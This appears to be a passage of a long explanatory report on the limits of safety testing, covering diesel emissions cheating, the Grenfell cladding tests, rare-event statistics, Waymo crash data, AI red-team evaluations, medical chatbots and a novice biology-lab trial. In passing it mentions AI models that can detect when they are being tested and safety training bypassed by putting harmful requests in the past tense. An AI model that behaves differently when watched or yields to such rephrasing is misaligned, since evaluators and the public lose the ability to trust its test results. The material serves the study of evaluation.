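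Results were weaker in Edinburgh and Glasgow, where roadside measurements showed an average fall of 60% and most diesels built after the change still exceeded the limit. A roadside sensor measures only a moment of each journey, and the sample may have contained many early models with the looser multiplier, so these results don't contradict the other findings. Older diesels also remain in use, and at the time of the Scottish study they were emitting four to eight times their limits.

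A test of new cars also can't detect faults that develop later. *Real driving emissions* (2026) reports measurements from Prague in which 3% of diesel cars produced half of the black carbon (soot) from diesel cars. Many of these cars probably had damaged or missing filters.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The main fuel was the new cladding, whose Reynobond 55 PE panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels flat. A specialist firm then either cut them for riveting to the wall or, as at Grenfell, folded them into shallow trays called cassettes that hang on rails.

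Arconic had tested both the riveted and cassette forms. According to Rydon Maintenance's *Phase 2 Module 2 Opening Submissions*, a cassette test in 2005 gave only class E, on a European scale that runs from A1, for materials that don't burn, down to F. Rydon was the main contractor and had an interest in blaming Arconic, but Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers* also reports, from the public inquiry, that the cassette performed disastrously and that Arconic kept the result from the market. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2*, an unofficial set of notes on the inquiry, records that a cassette gave off seven times more heat than the riveted form and that Arconic dismissed this as a rogue result.

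The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. It gave both forms class B, although it had never assessed the cassette form. It also said the panels could count as Class 0, a British grade for how readily flame spreads over a surface. An aluminium sheet does well on that measure regardless of the material behind it.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, in April 2014 to support the use of the panels on the tower. Harley passed it on to Rydon and the architects. The firms could have noticed that a panel's fire class doesn't establish that a whole wall is safe, but each seems to have assumed that somebody else was checking. The certificate would have misled even a careful reader about the cassettes.

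Most of the insulation behind the panels was RS5000, a plastic foam made by Celotex. Celotex failed a full-scale fire test in early 2014 and passed a second one that May. In these tests, a fire burns at the foot of a mock wall more than eight metres tall, and sensors record how quickly the heat climbs. The wall that passed had outer panels of fibre cement instead of aluminium and polyethylene. Celotex had also placed fire-resisting boards near the sensors and left them out of its published description. Roofing Today's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry final report reveals path to disaster* reports that the inquiry criticised the Building Research Establishment for running the tests in a way that left them open to manipulation.

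Even a pass obtained honestly would have applied only to a wall built from the same parts. After the fire, the British government tested several combinations at full scale. A wall with polyethylene-cored panels and foam like Celotex's failed in under nine minutes, while the same kind of foam passed behind panels with a core that barely burned. The polyethylene-cored panels also failed with non-combustible insulation. Testing the foam alone therefore could not have shown the tower's designers how the whole wall would behave in a fire.

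### Mistakes in reading an honest result

People also misread results that nobody has manipulated. The most common mistake is probably to take "no significant difference" to mean "no harm". Suppose a product doubles the risk of an injury from 1% to 2%, and testers compare 1,000 users with 1,000 non-users. They would expect about 20 injuries among users and 10 among non-users, but with so few injuries, the difference would fall short of statistical significance in more than half of such tests, and the product would wrongly appear safe.

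A better approach is to decide in advance how large an increase in risk would be unacceptable, and then check whether the test results rule it out. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration set such limits for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, manufacturers had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. Eventually they had to show it was below 1.3 times. This rule is one reason later heart trials of diabetes drugs recruited so many people at high risk.

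A pass also shows only that the result met the test's threshold, so harm may still be common. A child-resistant package can pass the American test even if one child in five opens it. A diesel could pass Europe's first road test while emitting twice the laboratory limit. To judge how common harm is, buyers need the measured result, which many certificates leave out.

Ratings mislead when people compare products that testers didn't intend them to compare, such as cars of different weights. In a frontal test, a car hits a barrier at a fixed speed, which roughly reproduces a crash with a car of its own weight. A small car and a large one can therefore both earn five stars, even though the small one will fare worse if they collide. By Lie and Tingvall's estimate of 7% per 100 kg, a driver whose car is 300 kg lighter would have about 22% more risk of injury, a larger difference than they found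 between two-star and three-star cars.

Finally, the product may change after the test. Kingspan, another insulation manufacturer, passed a full-scale fire test in 2005 with a wall containing its K15 foam. It then changed how it made the foam but kept citing the old result for years. When Kingspan tested a wall with the new version, it noted in an internal analysis that the foam "burnt very ferociously". Kingspan knew about that result, so this was more than a misreading, but a buyer could innocently rely on an outdated test of any product whose ingredients have changed under the same name.

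### Does a test stop predicting once it becomes a target?

The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, holds for some safety tests but not all. It fits diesel NOx emissions and low-tar cigarettes, which gave lower machine readings without any demonstrable benefit to health. But car manufacturers have designed for crash ratings for decades, and the ratings have still tracked deaths.

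Soot from the same diesels is an especially good counterexample because manufacturers had to meet limits for soot and NOx on the same laboratory cycle, with the same engineers and the same incentive to save money. Yet Anenberg and colleagues note that soot does not appear to have had the gap between laboratory and road that NOx had. This is probably because a soot filter is a physical barrier in the exhaust pipe that traps soot whether or not anyone is testing the car, while software can turn down NOx controls at any moment. So a target makes a test misleading mainly when passing the test costs less than reducing the harm.

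Crash tests show that designing products to pass a test can make them safer, within limits. The quarter-width frontal test that IIHS introduced in 2012 at first covered only the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned good ratings. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The original test had led manufacturers to protect drivers better, but buyers could learn little from it about how well the car protected a front passenger. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too.

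A test can also stop distinguishing between products because they have all improved. If nearly every car earns the top rating, the rating no longer helps a buyer choose, although the cars may be much safer than before. The correlation between test results and harm then weakens, as Goodhart's law predicts it would if manufacturers were gaming the test, so a weaker correlation does not prove that they are.

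To show that designing for a test made people safer, researchers need a measure that the manufacturer was not designing for, such as deaths or roadside emissions. That measure should improve more in products redesigned for the test than in similar products that weren't, and harms outside the test should not get worse. It also helps to know what the manufacturer changed. The evidence on Europe's road test for diesels comes close to this standard. Roadside sensors independently recorded the fall in NOx, and *Highly disaggregated particulate and gaseous vehicle emission factors* (2025) reports that the test greatly sped up the adoption of better NOx-control hardware.

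The evidence is less clear about how much of the improvement the road test itself caused. The test was introduced just after the Volkswagen scandal, when manufacturers faced prosecutions, lawsuits and much closer attention from regulators, so some might have cleaned up their cars anyway. But they had sold diesels that exceeded emissions limits on the road for years while the laboratory limits tightened, so it seems unlikely that most would have changed so quickly without a road test to pass. Varying the test conditions should help with any product that can detect when it is being tested, including some AI models.

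## How much can a clean test show about rare harm?

Even an honest test on the right people, using the product as intended, can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will record no deaths from it. If doctors then prescribe it to a million people, they should expect about 100 deaths from it. A count of zero does still rule out rates of harm above a level that is easy to calculate.

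### The rule of three

Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, and one user's result has no bearing on another's. The chance that all n people in a test escape harm is then (1 − p)^n. Testers can ask how large p would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5% chance of occurring:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients.

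If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If 60 of those patients have kidney disease, the limit for them is about 3/60, or 5%. A doctor who quotes the 0.1% to a kidney patient assumes that kidney disease doesn't change the risk.

The true rate could be far below the upper limit, which is not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overstatement grows when people combine several limits. If none of the 3,000 patients has any of ten different side effects, adding up the ten limits of 0.1% gives 1%. But the rule also applies to all ten side effects taken together, so the correct limit for the group is still 0.1%.

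Comparisons go wrong in a similar way. If a new drug harmed none of 300 patients and an old one harmed 10 of 2,000, the upper limit on the new drug's rate of harm is 1% and the old drug's estimated rate is 0.5%. Comparing a limit with an estimate gives no reason to prefer the old drug. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known, such as the record of similar drugs. This is sensible when the record is good, but it also lets a manufacturer that is optimistic about its own product understate the risk.

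Drug regulators have built these limits into their requirements. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out how many patients should take a drug before approval. It covers drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening.

| Patients | Length of treatment | Upper limit if nobody is harmed |
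|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The guideline gives the 3% figure and says that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. So regulators accept that some harms will emerge only after approval, which often happens. ICH asks for more patients if, for example, animal studies suggest a drug causes harm late in treatment, or if the drug offers only a small benefit. Extra patients treated for a few weeks can't make up for a shortage of patients treated for a year, because they reveal nothing about harm that begins in the ninth month.

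The rule of three also works only for harms that hardly ever happen without the product. Some patients in any large trial will have heart attacks, whatever drug they take. If a drug raises the rate from 1% to 1.1%, it harms one patient in 1,000, but a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Driverless cars

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing about 96 deaths.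 Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before the public used them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection hardly affects the two figures above. The figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths, and with 96 deaths the normal distribution is accurate enough.

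The robotaxi company Waymo has come close to that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate, about three people would have died over that many miles. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. That death belongs in the comparison because the human figures also include people whom somebody else hit.

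With one death instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, so the upper limit over 271.3 million miles is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The data therefore do not rule out a rate as high as the national 1.09. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

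The record does support a strong claim about serious injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo's figures imply that local human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, while its own cars had three. The upper limit for a count of three is 7.8, or 13% of the human figure, so luck can't explain the difference.

In three areas Waymo had no such crashes, and its website reports a 100% reduction for each. Multiplying the miles driven by the human crash rate shows how much these zeros are worth:

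| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. The Atlanta result, taken alone, is weak evidence.

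Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' institute that rates cars, have checked part of the record using crash reports for about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. They counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in the car to be hurt.

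Nearly all of this evidence came after the cars had begun to carry the public, as Kalra and Paddock expected. It also combines miles driven on several years of software versions. A new version has driven none of those miles, so anyone who applies the record to it must assume that the changes did not make it more dangerous.

### Clean tests of AI models

AI developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers in a *red-team* test, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security vendor that may gain if developers decide they need more testing, but the calculations are easy to check.

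They use a likelihood ratio, as Liu and Fan's analysis of animal tests does. Here the ratio is the chance of a clean result if the model is risky divided by the chance of a clean result if its risk is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the odds after a clean result, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety when the ratio is near 0.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, for the risky model and 0.9995^520, or 77.1%, for the acceptable one. The ratio is 0.77, as Kaur says. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was risky should now believe it at 44%. The same test is much more informative about common harms:

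| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

Kaur compares each failure rate with half of itself, but the test also gives only weak evidence when the comparison is with a perfectly safe model. Such a model would pass every time, so comparing it with a model that fails 0.1% of the time gives a ratio of 0.59.

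Kaur also calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to reject a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level. This is correct, since 0.99^299 is 4.95% and 298 prompts would fall just short. The calculation uses the rule of three again, and it doesn't conflict with the ratio of 0.77. A few hundred prompts can show that harmful answers are less common than one in 100, but they can't distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

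How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or lower. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the risky rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 prompts are feasible and concludes that no ordinary benchmark can give useful assurance about harms much rarer than about one in 70,000. Cheaper automated testing would raise that assumed limit, but each tenfold fall in the harm rate would still require ten times as many prompts.

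### When n trials count for fewer than n

All these calculations assume that each result is independent of the others. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Drug trials can have the same problem. If all 3,000 patients took pills from one clean batch, the trial provides very little evidence about how often the factory produces a contaminated batch.

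Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

> effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of related trials in a group, and ρ is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as only 520/1.9, or about 274, independent trials. That is fewer than the 299 needed for a clean result to rule out a harm rate of 1%. In groups of 25, they would count as about 153. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate for counts of rare events, but any positive correlation makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

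Developers rarely publish enough information to apply it. Kaur's example is the document that Anthropic, an AI company, published about its Claude 2 model. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and four prompts produced a bad answer. Users would want to know what share of the answers were bad, but Anthropic gave only the number of prompts that produced a bad answer.

More trials do not help if they come from the wrong population, as with the hypothetical product that nobody tested on frail people. If a test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, a clean result on a million other prompts still allows an overall harm rate of about 1%. A clean result on 300 prompts drawn at random from real use would also limit the rate to about 1%.

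Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real users. Prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. But most of those users were not trying to do harm, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these messages. Nobody outside the companies seems to have enough examples of real attacks to check this.

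The same problem limits Waymo's record, which compares driving only on surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how the cars handled construction sites. Another 271 million miles on surface streets would have provided little evidence about that risk.

### Harsher tests

Testers can make up for the shortage of rare events by staging them. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once in every million miles. If a company stages 300 such incidents on a test track with a dummy and the car never hits it, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision at no more than 1% per incident. At one incident per million miles, that is at most one collision per 100 million miles. To reach that limit by ordinary driving, the company would need 300 million miles without hitting a child. The calculation works only if the staged incidents resemble real ones and the company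 knows how often real ones happen. It also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to stage.

Engineers test electronic parts at high temperatures to speed up the reactions that wear them out. The speedup depends on the *activation energy*, the energy a reaction needs to start. If that is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in the oven equal nearly nine years of use at 55°C. If it is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is about 22, and the same test equals about two and a half years. The test result alone doesn't show which activation energy is right. To find out, engineers have to test at several temperatures, and they must then assume that the same reaction causes failures at normal temperatures.

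With drugs, that assumption often fails. In the 1970s, researchers found that very large doses of saccharin, a sweetener, gave male rats bladder tumours. Later work traced the tumours to a mechanism that does not appear to operate in people, and in 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. High-dose tests can also miss harm, since many of the reactions that led to drug withdrawals were unrelated to dose.

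For AI models, a harsher test is a skilled attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. Kaur imagines attackers who break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one of their campaigns fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same ratio when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attackers also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. Readers therefore need to know how often the attackers break both unsafe and acceptable models, and developers who publish a single success rate don't tell them. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

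A successful attack shows that a model can fail, but not how often it will. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to come up in use, and can miss others by trying the wrong inputs.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Another way to get around this limit is to count near-failures, as drug regulators already do for liver damage. When a drug injures patients' liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, about one in ten of those patients will die or need a transplant, according to a rule of thumb known as Hy's law. If two of 3,000 trial patients have such an injury and both recover, no one has died, but the rule suggests that about one in 15,000 patients taking the drug would die or need a transplant.

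Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, apply a similar idea to AI models. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a prompt at first but comply on the hundredth attempt. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts tends to shrink −ln p by a constant factor.

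Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The rest follows by extrapolation:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability that the worst prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The actual method fits a line to the ten worst prompts in the test instead of using two points. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have been clean here, yet the forecast is that some prompt will work one time in 50.

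To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened on up to 90,000 others. For the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, where a large ratio makes little practical difference. Underestimates should worry a developer most, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

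Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term for making the substance, which is closer to real misuse. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

The method has been checked only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Popular models answer billions of prompts, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts would have to extend about a million times beyond its data. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far. They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, but attackers learn from each other and change their methods. A developer can draw test prompts from past conversations, as in deployment simulation, but those won't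 include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

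## Do AI capability tests predict results with real users?

Harm depends both on how often a model gives dangerous answers and on what people do with them, so the rate of dangerous answers is not enough to predict it. Benefits also depend on how people use a model's answers. A model may be able to name a disease or plan a laboratory procedure in a capability test, yet the people who use it may do no better than they would have without it.

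According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. The report calls this problem the *evaluation gap* and gives three reasons for it. First, many *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, even a sound benchmark leaves out how different people will use the system. Third, nobody can anticipate every failure. For example, researchers have got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

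This definition leaves open whether tests overstate or understate how well a model performs in use. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often overstate practical usefulness, but that a model can also do worse in a test than elsewhere. Overstatement should be the greater concern for a hospital that wants to buy a system, while a regulator who fears misuse should worry more about understatement. Researchers have to measure both the test score and the result in use to find out which error occurred.

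### Two earlier medical systems

Hospitals had this problem before chatbots. Epic, which sells patient-record software, built a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from their record. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

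In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, but moving the alert threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and leaves the AUC unchanged. A more likely explanation is that the model relied on doctors' suspicions. In a 2024 study, also in Michigan, Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before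 a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model was much less accurate before they suspected one, when a warning would have been most useful.

Google's eye-screening system looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina, and it was about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports what happened when nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected were supposed to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

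In a later study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, however, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists. So the laboratory score had been roughly right about the model's accuracy, but it didn't cover the lighting, the internet connection or the journey to the specialist, which also matter in a clinic.

### The public and medical chatbots

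Chatbot users also have to describe their own case and interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people could do this. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

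Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, then chose a level of care and named conditions that might explain them. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main results, and the rest come from the trial itself.

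| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About the same as people using a model |

The models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing the level of care, and the level of care matters more to someone who is ill. A developer who tested only whether the models could name conditions would have overrated them, even if users had given them every detail. Models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than people using them at naming conditions, but only 12 points higher at choosing care.

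Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% of cases when they were given the full scenario. This drop was largely because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The loss from model to user was larger. About half of the users whose model had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models often suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and users had little basis for choosing between them.

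Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Newsmax describes two people with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" got the correct advice to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache got advice to lie down in a dark room.

According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, about half of the mistakes seemed to come from user error. Blaming the users seems a little unfair, because patients have always left out important facts and doctors learn to ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and asked about the patient's history already had the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. A chatbot for the public should be able to ask for some of the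 missing facts.

A developer who tested with simulated patients would have missed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it identified a relevant condition far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results also varied less and were only weakly related to those of real people. A model playing a patient probably writes more complete messages than a worried person and is better at picking out the useful part of a reply.

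The trial used made-up symptoms, and Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, told CNA that people may ask about these differently from their own. Someone who really has the symptoms can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover, but may also be too ill or frightened to type much. The trial therefore can't show exactly how large the gap is for real patients.

Users with medical training can do much better with a language model, though not always. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But in a 2024 trial led by Goh, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a model and 74% without. The model alone scored considerably higher, so its own score did not show how much it would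 help the doctors. Perhaps the students knew too little about rheumatic diseases to overrule the model, while the doctors trusted their own first impressions.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial used models from 2024. OpenAI told CNA, citing internal data, that its newer models are significantly better at health questions. That may be true, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could have added at most about five points. A newer model would have to be better at getting the facts out of people and explaining which suggestion to take seriously to close the 60-point gap.

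Hua and colleagues tested the first of these skills in models available in July 2026. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as one about a patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and later reveal something dangerous. They ran each case once on three models meant to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, the patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin, but no model asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming, as with chest pain. They also corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of the 9 runs where the patient stated one.

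Adding a short instruction to ask questions first reduced early advice from 9 runs to none, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The study was small and used scripted and simulated patients, and early advice isn't always unsafe. The results suggest that newer models can still miss facts that users don't volunteer, but they can't show how often this harms real people.

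Researchers also disagree about tests of the models alone. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product, recommended too little urgency in more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) counters that such failures depend partly on how the models are tested. The researchers seem to have moderated their position, since an earlier version claimed that the format, "not model capability", drives the failures. No published trial appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' comparison using members of the public and 2026 models.

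### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and developers worry that models that can answer experts' questions about viruses might also help a beginner make one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in 2025. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. Based on these scores, novices seem to have access to a better adviser than an expert.

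Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions on how to reach them.

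The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so these results don't rule out that the models helped.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from slightly negative to large and positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one.

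Forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. Both figures were much too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial can't show that they misjudged how much a model helps in relative terms. The absolute risk is lower than they feared, because even doubling the 6.6% completion rate would leave most novices unable to finish.

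The models may also have helped people make partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone with more time might have turned that progress into a finished product.

The written tests overstated the models' usefulness partly because experts wrote the questions, and experts know what to ask and can often spot a wrong answer. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and the novices had trouble getting correct ones. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

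The laboratory trial also had unrealistic conditions. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work. But the participants could work only during the sessions and had received only four hours of training in how to use a model. These conditions bias the result in opposite directions, so the trial could have overstated or understated the danger.

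The result is even harder to apply to current models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced systems. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to these novices using models from mid-2025. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove an obstacle that stopped many of them, but most could still fail because they lack manual skill. No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

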